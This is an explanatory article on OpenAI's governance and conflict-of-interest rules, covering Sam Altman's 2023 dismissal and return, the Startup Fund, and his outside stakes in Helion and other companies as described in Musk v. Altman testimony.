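The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI barred directors with a stake in the company from voting when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The rule didn't cover directors' investments in other companies, or decisions that never reached the board. In November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He owned no shares in OpenAI, so he couldn't vote himself back in, as Matt Mullenweg probably did at Automattic. But most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

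Much of the evidence comes from sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, an early donor, accused Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman of enriching themselves at the charity's expense. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Some witnesses had interests of their own. Shivon Zilis, a former director, works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

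### Who could vote under the 2019 rule

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In March 2019 it announced a company, OpenAI LP, that could raise money from investors and offer employees something like shares. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and all investors and employees signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if this cost them their whole stake.

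The announcement set two limits on the nonprofit's directors:

- Only a minority of them could hold a stake in the company at any one time.
- Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay them.

In one respect, OpenAI's voting rule went further than the laws on related-party transactions, which apply only to deals. The rule also barred directors with a financial stake from voting on decisions such as whether to delay a profitable AI model for more safety tests.

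The announcement restricted only voting. A director with a stake could apparently still prepare the decision and argue for it, so the rule required abstention rather than full recusal. The announcement also didn't specify who would decide whether a question involved a conflict. A director can nearly always argue that a profitable product helps the mission by paying for research, and if the board accepted that argument, directors with a stake could vote too.

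Three of the board's eight members at the time, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, were employees. Altman's initial reason for taking no stake was to keep a majority of the board independent of the company, according to Fortune (2023). If he had taken one, half the board would have had a stake or a close tie to one: the three employees and Reid Hoffman, an outside director whose charitable foundation had invested in OpenAI LP.

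Because Altman had no stake in the company, he could vote on everything the rule covered. That made some sense for votes on payouts to investors, but he was also the company's chief executive, and his job and reputation depended on its success. Under New York's definition of independence, an employee of a nonprofit's affiliate isn't independent, whether or not he owns shares.

A vote by directors without stakes doesn't guarantee a good bargain either. In 2023 the board approved a contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained greater rights to OpenAI's technology. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer at $1,500 an hour and told him which facts to assume. OpenAI's lawyer replied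 that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion, and Schizer said it could have been more.

### Ties that the rule left out

Altman also invested in companies that could become OpenAI's suppliers or customers. Suppose he had owned 20% of a chip maker that wanted to sell OpenAI $500 million of chips. A high price would have benefited him but hurt both OpenAI's investors and its mission. The 2019 rule applied only where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, so it wouldn't have stopped him from voting. Ordinary conflict law still covered such deals. Zilis testified that Altman and Brockman disclosed their interests and didn't vote when the board considered buying power from the energy company Helion (Local News Matters, 2026).

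The rule didn't cover ties between directors. In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a stake, then worth $10 million, in his family office, the firm that manages his wealth. The American Bazaar quotes an email in which Jared Birchall, the head of Musk's family office, suggested that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Because of this tie, Brockman might not have counted as disinterested under Delaware law in a deal with one of Altman's companies, even if he owned no shares in that company.

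The 2019 rule concerned only stakes in OpenAI, so it didn't cover Zilis's tie to Musk, a future competitor. When Musk left the board in 2018, she asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly to keep information flowing", and he said yes. She joined the board in 2020 and had twins with Musk in 2021. She told Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father in July 2022, when a media outlet was about to report it. The board let her stay, and she testified that she didn't discuss her work at OpenAI with Musk while she was a director. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that she stepped down after he launched the AI company xAI.

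### The OpenAI Startup Fund

In late 2021 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund to invest in other AI companies. By May 2023 the fund had commitments of $175 million from Microsoft and other outside investors, and it had backed the legal software company Harvey and the video editor Descript. Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) found from securities filings that the fund's legal owner was Altman, not OpenAI or its nonprofit. Altman once called it a "corporate venture fund", which would normally mean that the corporation owned it.

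An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the easiest way to start quickly, and that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary. According to Fortune (2024), Altman hadn't invested his own money in the fund, and OpenAI said he wouldn't benefit from it financially. Fund managers commonly keep about 20% of the profits, which would be $35 million if the fund doubled its $175 million. If OpenAI's account is right, Altman gave up any such share.

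Even without a share of the profits, Altman had power over the fund. He had raised the money and made investment decisions, according to ThePrint. A start-up backed by the fund might buy OpenAI's models, or compete with a company in which Altman had personally invested. Axios asked whether any contract would have stopped him from keeping the fund if his dismissal had stood, and got no answer. Mullenweg's private ownership of wordpress.org created the same difficulty for Automattic.

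Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who joined OpenAI's board in late 2021, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned the fund. She said he had meanwhile "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company, according to the excerpt in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*. OpenAI's explanation is about whether he stood to profit, and Toner's complaint is that he didn't disclose his ownership, so both could be right. But the other directors needed to know about his ownership to judge for themselves whether it mattered. In the spring of 2024, Altman transferred control of the fund to Ian Hathaway, one of its partners.

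### What the directors heard about products and safety

A rule about who may vote is useful only if the board gets to vote. Toner said on the same podcast that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. She later testified that they had learned of it from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Zilis supported her account, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reported. In Altman's defence, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, and few boards expect to approve every product. But this board existed to put safety ahead of sales, and it had no chance to ask whether the launch put the two in conflict.

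The complaints about safety reviews are more serious. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board to examine risky models before release. Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval, and that Altman told the directors a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need a review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the review. Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she was describing her own conversation with Altman, so her evidence is stronger than most of what the directors had at the time.

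Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that she came to doubt what Altman was telling it. A chief executive who controls what the board is told can influence all its decisions, even when he does not vote.

In OpenAI's response to Toner's podcast, Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, said an independent review had found that concerns about product safety were not the reason for Altman's dismissal, PYMNTS reported. That finding doesn't settle whether Altman told the directors about ChatGPT or the fund. At the trial, Altman spoke of "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

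### From nine directors to six

At the start of 2023 the board's nine members were the three employees and six outsiders. Hoffman left in March to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies. Zilis also left that year, as did Will Hurd, a former congressman who was running for president. By November nobody had replaced them.

Hoffman and Zilis left because of conflicts, as a good policy would recommend, but their departures helped end the outsiders' majority. Six outsiders could have outvoted the three employees on the board, but once only three outsiders remained, they needed an employee's vote to dismiss Altman.

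Yet Sutskever thought the departures had made a dismissal possible. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he had considered it for at least a year but had to wait until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Some of the outsiders who left had evidently been independent on paper, but he thought they were unlikely to act against Altman. Legal tests of independence are based on jobs and money, and rarely on friendship.

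| Director | Role at OpenAI | Stake in the company | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None held directly | Dismissed, lost his seat |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chair | Yes | Lost his seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | Voted for dismissal |
| Adam D'Angelo | Outsider | None reported | Voted for dismissal |
| Tasha McCauley | Outsider | None reported | Voted for dismissal |
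| Helen Toner | Outsider | None reported | Voted for dismissal |

It is unclear whether the 2019 rule applied to the decision to dismiss Altman. If it did, and no other policy changed who could vote, Sutskever and Brockman would have had to abstain because they held stakes, while Altman could have voted on his own dismissal because he held none. The three outsiders would have outvoted him three to one. If the rule didn't apply, they needed the vote of Sutskever, whose stake would later be worth billions.

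### The dismissal and the return

Sutskever first told the three outsiders his concerns in conversation, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He then sent the three a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He used self-deleting email because he feared a leak. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

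The board dismissed Altman by video call on Friday 17 November and removed Brockman as a director. It said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid". The nonprofit's legal control over the company worked as its founders had designed it. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI but couldn't overrule the decision, because the board didn't answer to shareholders, as Confino (2023) explained.

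Microsoft and the staff had other ways to press the board. Brockman quit the same day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed Altman, and the company offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. According to Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force*, 90% of the technical staff threatened to resign.

Many employees presumably trusted Altman, but they also had money at stake. Investors were planning to buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The research firm Sacra puts the technical staff's pay at $925,000 a year or more, with about a third of it in cash. The rest, roughly $620,000 a year, was in a stake whose value depended partly on Altman's ability to raise money. The 2019 rule kept directors with such stakes from voting, but employees could pressure the board without a vote, because they could leave together and Microsoft had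 promised to hire them.

In a meeting with the directors, OpenAI's executives argued that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. A charity that exists to make AI safe could in principle prefer no company to a dangerous one. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he didn't think these were such circumstances. He later said he regretted his part in the dismissal, according to Fortune (2023). He testified that he hadn't been worried about losing his stake.

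By the following Tuesday the board had agreed to bring Altman back. Altman testified that his conditions included a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she had been concerned that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who had left (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman and Brockman didn't get their seats back at first, but Altman had helped decide who would oversee him, even though the board had just dismissed him for a lack of candour.

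### The outsiders' own ties

OpenAI's lawyers later questioned whether the directors who dismissed Altman were impartial. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that, as Sutskever recalled, criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman complained to her about it while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Sutskever and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and Sutskever at one point supported the idea. If Toner knew of this, she had a personal reason to want Altman gone, though she was entitled to object to a chief executive who wanted to remove a critical director.

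Over the weekend after the dismissal, the directors talked with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that Toner was the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Toner was linked to Anthropic through her past ties to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which had ties to Holden Karnofsky, who was married to the Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. That link is too remote to count as a financial interest, and OpenAI had said in its 2019 announcement that it would merge with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a dangerous race.

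D'Angelo had a more direct business interest. He ran the question-and-answer website Quora, whose app Poe offered chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. This made Quora both a customer of OpenAI and in some ways a competitor. Nobody has shown that this influenced his vote, but his senior role at Quora put him in the position that the 2019 rule failed to address in Altman's case.

### The WilmerHale review

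Taylor and Summers formed a committee to investigate the dismissal, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report, so outsiders can't check the conclusions against the evidence.

According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" and that its public statement had accurately given its reasons. The board removed Altman because of a loss of trust, not because of concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. But WilmerHale also found that the board had acted in haste, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate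 removal".

That last finding is narrow, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing obliges it to. The finding about safety is compatible with Toner's account, because directors can lose trust in someone who misinforms them about safety reviews even if they don't believe any particular model is dangerous.

Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, and neither is known to have had a stake in the outcome. But they had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. If they had decided that the old board was right, they would have had to call that agreement a mistake and perhaps restart the crisis. The usual tests of disinterest don't cover this pressure. A committee appointed by a court, like the trustees of the Howard Hughes institute, would have faced less of it.

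### A defeated safeguard or a careless board

Altman's critics think the safeguard worked until people with money at stake overpowered it. The directors complained that they couldn't do their job without honest information, and they had the legal right to act on that complaint. They lost their seats although no court or regulator had found that they acted improperly, and even WilmerHale accepted that they had the power to dismiss Altman. On this view, a better conflict policy would have made little difference, because the threat came from people who had no board vote and so couldn't be recused.

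OpenAI's defenders blame the directors. Sutskever's testimony is the best evidence for this view because he voted with the other directors. He called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He hadn't checked her accounts with the people involved, and he knew of no other director who had, even though his memo suggested people to interview. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

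The directors had a reason for secrecy before the dismissal, since the people who could have confirmed the memo worked for Altman and might have told him about it. That reason no longer applied once Altman was out, and the directors could then have given the staff and Microsoft a detailed account of their reasons. They could also have put him on leave while outside lawyers investigated, which would have given him a chance to answer. Instead, hundreds of employees had to decide whether to support a chief executive they knew, with only a one-line accusation to explain his dismissal.

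The directors seem to have handled the dismissal badly. Better preparation would probably have won them more time and perhaps kept some senior staff on their side. It is less likely that it would have prevented the dismissal from being reversed, because the employees would still have had a share sale to lose and an offer from Microsoft to accept, however strong the evidence.

### The new conflict policy

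OpenAI announced that Altman would rejoin the board when it published WilmerHale's findings. Three new outside directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, would join as well, all of whom had held senior posts at large organisations. OpenAI has since changed its structure, and Altman is now the only executive among the nonprofit's eight directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

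The company also promised new governance guidelines, an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. The hotline could help with the problem Toner and McCauley described, because it lets staff report concerns without depending on Altman. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't explain how the conflict policy had changed, including whether directors would have to report every fund and company they owned, or leave the room when the board discussed one of them.

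## Sam Altman's outside investments and the limits of recusal

Sam Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, but at the end of 2025 he held more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with it. The largest holding by far was about a third of Helion Energy, a start-up that hopes to sell electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman says he recused himself from OpenAI's decisions about Helion. But he had originally suggested working with the company, and he later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in it. OpenAI declined to invest but obtained a right to buy Helion's power, and Helion then told investors about that right. Much of this came out in *Musk v. Altman*, which ended in May 2026 without a ruling on whether Altman had handled his conflicts properly.

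### Nine companies on a list

Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, before he became OpenAI's chief executive, and he kept investing afterwards. The Wall Street Journal's 2024 investigation *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich* reported his estimate that he and his funds had invested in more than 400 companies, and valued the holdings he controlled at $2.8 billion or more. OpenAI could hardly avoid dealing with some of these companies.

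On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the main values at the end of 2025: $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs. Together these stakes were worth about $2.6 billion, well over half of Altman's wealth, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion. The list also included the chip maker Cerebras, Lattice, Humane, Software Applications, Formation Bio and the social media company Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by then.

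In its account of the trial, Reuters doesn't say who at OpenAI approved the deals with Stripe, Retro Biosciences and those last four companies, or what Altman did during the negotiations. His role in the cases below is clearer. Two of them involve companies that weren't on the list, Stoke Space and Merge Labs.

| Company | Altman's interest | Business with OpenAI | Altman's part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
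| Reddit | Over $600 million in 2024, since sold | Content deal | Took part in the talks | Deal in May 2024, with final terms left to the board |
| Helion | About a third of the company | Rights to buy power | Suggested working together, later recused himself | Agreements in 2024 and March 2026 |
| Helion | About a third of the company | Investment of about $500 million | Proposed it, but was out of the formal decision | OpenAI declined |
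| Stoke Space | Shares held through his family office | Purchase or controlling stake | Approached the company | Talks ended |
| Merge Labs | Board seat, no shares | Financial backing | Helped to found Merge Labs | OpenAI announced its backing in January 2026 |

The size of a deal is a poor guide to the size of the conflict. Molo questioned Altman about a $10 billion computing deal with Cerebras, and The Information's *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips* later reported a larger sum. But Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million. If the deal had doubled the value of his shares, his gain would have been about 1/500 of the value of his Helion stake. For an interest that small, disclosure and an abstention would normally be enough.

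Altman's stake in Helion is at the other extreme. A 1% change in its value was worth $16.5 million, or 250 times the $66,000 salary OpenAI paid him in 2024.

In the summer of 2025, Altman proposed that OpenAI buy the rocket maker Stoke Space or take a controlling stake in it, partly to build data centres in space, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, the couple's family office. People close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active after the newspaper asked about them.

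Merge Labs, which is developing a link between brains and computers, is a milder case. Altman owns no shares, so he wouldn't profit directly if OpenAI paid it too much. But as a director he owes loyalty to Merge Labs as well as to OpenAI, and a founder usually wants his new company to succeed whether or not he owns any of it.

### Reddit: in the room but not in the vote

In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay to use Reddit's content. Altman's stake in Reddit had been worth more than $600 million on the day the company went public two months earlier, and The Wall Street Journal calculated that the stake gained $69 million in value on news of the deal. GeekWire, which followed the trial by audio livestream, put the deal's total value at $200 million.

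OpenAI told the newspaper in 2024 that Altman hadn't led the negotiations. At the trial he acknowledged taking part in them, which doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement. He said the deal came out of mediation after a threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to join because he knew the most about the matter. He also said that other people from OpenAI were in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms. He called this a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

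Altman's conduct was closer to abstention than to recusal, because he helped negotiate the terms and left only the approval to others. Delaware law can protect such a deal if informed, disinterested directors approve it, so Altman may have done nothing unlawful. But the directors could only accept or reject the terms they were given, and they couldn't know whether another negotiator would have obtained a lower price.

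The board had a practical reason for including Altman, but OpenAI could also have used his knowledge by having him brief its negotiators and then leave the talks to them.

### Helion: suggesting a supplier

Altman became chairman of the fusion company Helion in 2015, shortly after recruiting it into Y Combinator's start-up programme. In 2021 he put $375 million of his own money into its $500 million funding round. Helion has no revenue, and no company has yet shown that fusion can produce power at a commercial price. Helion is building its first plant in Washington state and has agreed to supply Microsoft with power from 2028.

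In late 2022 Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion. He testified that he had vouched for it as a good deal. Two years later the companies signed an agreement that Altman described as giving OpenAI an "opportunity" to buy future power. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" and didn't sign it. According to Zilis, he had also abstained when the board considered Helion before she left in 2023.

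When Molo asked what the recusal had meant in practice, Altman replied that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". It therefore began only after he had chosen the company and recommended it. A board that hears about only one fusion company from its chief executive may never ask whether another fusion company or a gas plant would suit OpenAI better. California's self-dealing law addresses this problem for charities by requiring directors to ask whether they could have got a better arrangement elsewhere.

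Altman also agreed that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went into securing energy and computing power, including while he chaired Helion. This makes full recusal difficult, because his interest isn't limited to deals with Helion. If another supplier offered OpenAI cheap power for 20 years, Altman would have a reason to find fault with the offer, because accepting it would reduce OpenAI's need for power from Helion. A policy that keeps him out of Helion's deals would still let him negotiate this one.

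### The $500 million proposal

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that Altman had proposed a much larger commitment by OpenAI, roughly half of the $1 billion or so that Helion hoped to raise. Helion was short of cash and behind on its promise to demonstrate a breakthrough. The deal would have valued it at about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025.

Investors value a private company by the price of its newest shares, so when they pay more per share, the older shares are also worth more on paper. At a valuation of $5.4 billion, Altman's stake of about 31% was worth $1.65 billion. If the $35 billion valuation included the $1 billion of new money, the older shares would have been worth $34 billion, and Altman's part of them about $10.4 billion. He would have gained about $8.7 billion on paper without investing more, while OpenAI would have received 1.4% of Helion for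 its $500 million.

Most of that gain wouldn't have come from OpenAI's money. Suppose Helion was really worth only $5.4 billion before the deal. With $1 billion of new cash it would be worth $6.4 billion, and OpenAI's 1.4% would be worth about $91 million. OpenAI would have overpaid by $409 million. The benefit would have gone to Helion's earlier shareholders, including about $125 million to Altman. OpenAI's nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company, so its share of the loss would have been about $100 million.

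If Helion was worth $34 billion, OpenAI would have paid a fair price and Altman would have gained nothing at OpenAI's expense. But Helion has no sales that could be used to check that valuation. This makes a conflict of interest more dangerous, because an honest analyst could defend almost any number.

The paper gain could still help Altman. He has pledged shares in start-ups as collateral for a JPMorgan line of credit, which he has used to make more investments. If his Helion shares are part of the collateral, a higher valuation could let him borrow more without selling any.

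Altman's lack of OpenAI shares makes the conflict worse, because he would have borne almost none of the $409 million loss. His only exposure to OpenAI is a tiny one through an old Y Combinator investment. Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* that Altman calls having no shares a "big trust-destroying thing" and now thinks it was a mistake not to take any.

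Owning shares in OpenAI would have reduced Altman's conflict but not removed it. With a 3.5% stake, he would have lost about $14 million on the overpayment and gained $125 million through Helion. The loss and gain would have cancelled out only if he had owned as large a share of OpenAI as of Helion. Owning shares would also have brought back the conflict between profit and mission that OpenAI's 2019 voting rule was meant to control.

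### What the staff did

Altman was formally recused from the investment decision, but OpenAI's employees had to assess the proposal. Those who reviewed it doubted that Helion's technology would work. OpenAI had set up a Slack channel to discuss the deal, but some employees avoided the channel because they feared their messages could end up in court.

Recusal from the vote does little about this problem. Directors who decide on an investment rely on forecasts, technical reviews and comparisons of alternatives that other people have prepared. If those people work for the founder, they know what he wants, and he will still set their pay and choose their projects after the decision. Even without pressure from him, an engineer who thinks the reactor won't work may call it "challenging" or write nothing.

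The federal tax rules keep a founder's subordinates off the committee that approves a deal, but don't stop them from preparing the committee's papers. OpenAI's board could close this gap by having its audit committee hire its own fusion experts and choose the staff for the review. Those employees would report to the committee until the review was finished, and a director would have a say in their next performance evaluation. The founder could answer written questions. This process would be slow and expensive for an office lease but reasonable for a $500 million investment in the chief executive's largest holding.

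Barring a founder from proposing such deals would also help. If OpenAI needs fusion power, its energy staff can invite offers from several companies, including Helion. The case for Helion would then come from its own salespeople, whom everyone expects to be biased, rather than from Altman.

In OpenAI's favour, staff had doubts and the company didn't invest. Someone could refuse the chief executive, which nobody could do for long at the Howard Hughes institute or Automattic. Business Today doesn't report who made the decision or why, so it is hard to tell how much the conflict policy contributed. OpenAI was also cutting back on side projects at the time and might have refused anyway.

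### A right to buy power

OpenAI's later agreement with Helion gave it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035, as much as 100 plants of the size Helion plans to build with the steelmaker Nucor would produce. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (Lamba, March 2026) cited a report that the companies were discussing an initial guarantee of 12.5% of Helion's production. Altman testified that he knew of the March agreement but not its details.

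A right to buy is much safer for OpenAI than an investment, because OpenAI can presumably leave the right unused if Helion's reactors never work. But Helion could immediately show prospective investors that a famous company might become a very large customer, and Altman benefits as a shareholder if that persuades them to pay more. An audit committee that looked only at OpenAI's costs might approve such an agreement without much thought, so it should also ask what the agreement is worth to the other side and whether OpenAI is being paid for that value.

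Helion raised $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). Thrive Capital, which Business Today describes as closely associated with Altman, led the round. Calculated as before, Altman's stake would have been worth about $4.6 billion if he had kept all his shares, a paper gain of nearly $3 billion. *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that the round had grown to $500 million by September, though there were doubts about whether Helion would meet its deadline for Microsoft.

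Factors other than OpenAI contributed to the rise. Investors were eager for anything that might power data centres, and Helion had announced that its test machine had exceeded 150 million degrees Celsius. But an investor who also hoped to do business with OpenAI may have had a further reason to invest.

SoftBank's dealings with Helion raise that concern more directly. Altman asked SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, to back Helion while it was finalizing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. SoftBank may have just liked Helion, and there is no evidence that OpenAI gave it better terms in return. But it is hard for an investor to treat a request from the head of a company it is about to fund like any other. Altman had nothing to recuse himself from, because OpenAI had no say in whether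 SoftBank invested in Helion. Only a rule against asking OpenAI's investors, suppliers and customers to back his own companies would have covered the request.

### Leaving Helion's board

Altman stepped down as Helion's chairman in March 2026 because Helion and OpenAI wanted to explore working together on a large scale. He wrote that this would "make things easier for both companies" and that he would keep a financial interest but stay out of negotiations (Business Today, 2026). He had done much the same at the nuclear company Oklo a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*.

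Leaving Helion's board freed Altman from conflicting duties. As its chairman he had a duty to get Helion a high price, and as OpenAI's chief executive he had a duty to get a low one. Helion's directors can also now discuss their negotiating position without him. But the value of his Helion shares still depends on what OpenAI does. The remaining conflict would have been smaller if he had sold the shares and stayed on as an unpaid chairman.

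Altman would find it hard to sell a third of Helion. Few buyers could afford it, and other investors might take the sale as a sign that the person who knew the company best had lost faith in it. He could instead promise to give any profit from the stake to charity, which would remove most of his financial motive but not his wish to see Helion succeed. Or OpenAI could refuse to deal with Helion while Altman holds a large stake. OpenAI would lose little by refusing until Helion has electricity to sell, but more if fusion works and OpenAI's competitors buy the power.

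A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI and had left Helion's board so that the two companies could explore partnerships.

### The audit committee and the chair

After Altman returned in 2023, OpenAI's new board adopted a stricter conflict policy and set up an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. Some of the directors who had dismissed him had felt they knew too little about his investments to judge who would benefit from a deal. A standing committee improves on this because it can keep a full list of his holdings and check each new deal against it.

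OpenAI has never published the details of the policy. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee reviews a deal before or after the negotiations, or whether it can hire its own advisers. They also don't know whether it knew that Altman was going to approach Stoke Space or SoftBank. When the Journal raised these issues in April 2026, the board's chair, Bret Taylor, praised Altman as "uniquely qualified" to lead the company, which doesn't explain how the board checks his deals.

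Taylor also has a conflict. In February 2024, less than three months after joining OpenAI's board, he launched Sierra, a company that makes customer service chatbots for businesses. Sierra had raised $110 million and was a customer of OpenAI. Taylor said he would recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap" (Robison, 2024, *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*). He argued that his work at OpenAI was governance, not daily operations, and that Sierra didn't compete directly with OpenAI.

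His promise works well for a contract between the two companies, because the board can see it coming and he can leave the room, but less well for strategy. Sierra's costs go up if OpenAI raises the price of its models, and Sierra gains a powerful competitor if OpenAI builds its own customer service product. In 2026 OpenAI's head of products, Fidji Simo, told staff to concentrate on professional and business users, which brings OpenAI closer to Sierra's market. A chair who left every discussion about business customers would miss much of the board's work.

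The promise also leaves open who decides whether there is an overlap. The audit committee should decide without Taylor, because a person with a conflict is badly placed to judge how far it extends. Reid Hoffman chose to leave OpenAI's board in 2023 because of his investments in other AI companies. The board presumably accepted a weaker remedy for Taylor because it needed an experienced chair after the crisis.

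### Brockman's stake and his ties to Altman

If Altman recuses himself from a negotiation with Helion, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would be the obvious person to take over, but he also owns shares in Helion. He disclosed this on 4 May 2026 while testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). He also held shares in Cerebras at various times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy it. He still has the share of Altman's family office that Altman gave him in 2017.

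If that is the same family office that invested in Stoke Space, Brockman would have had an indirect interest in that proposal too. An organisation can't rely on recusal if the founder's natural replacement has some of the same investments.

Altman's and Brockman's shares in Helion could also matter for tax, because insiders' holdings are added up to see whether they pass the 35% threshold. Altman's stake alone is a little below that. Brockman still counts as an insider because he left the nonprofit's board less than five years ago. If voting power matches share ownership, a Brockman stake of 2% to 5% would put Helion over the threshold. Even then, it is uncertain whether the tax would apply to a purchase by OpenAI's company rather than by the nonprofit itself.

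Musk's lawyers argued that Brockman had supported Altman's plans for a for-profit company because of what he stood to gain. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, and he had invested none of his own money, AP reported in *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). He hesitated to call himself loyal to Altman when a lawyer pressed him, Khaleej Times reported.

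His $30 billion stake in OpenAI makes him less likely to favour Altman's other companies at OpenAI's expense. The stake is about 3.5% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation, so the hypothetical overpayment to Helion would have cost him about $14 million, leaving him with a net loss unless he owns a fair amount of Helion. His stake creates a stronger conflict over the mission. A decision that reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, such as delaying a model for more safety tests, would cost him about $300 million.

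### A verdict on timing

The jury never had to weigh this evidence, because it found that Musk had sued too late. He had sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the nine jurors reached their verdict on 18 May 2026 in less than two hours. OpenAI argued that the three-year time limit had run out, because Musk's direct donations ended in 2017 and OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

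The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at the charity's expense, so the result was not substantive on the question that matters here, although OpenAI's lead lawyer called it "a substantive one".

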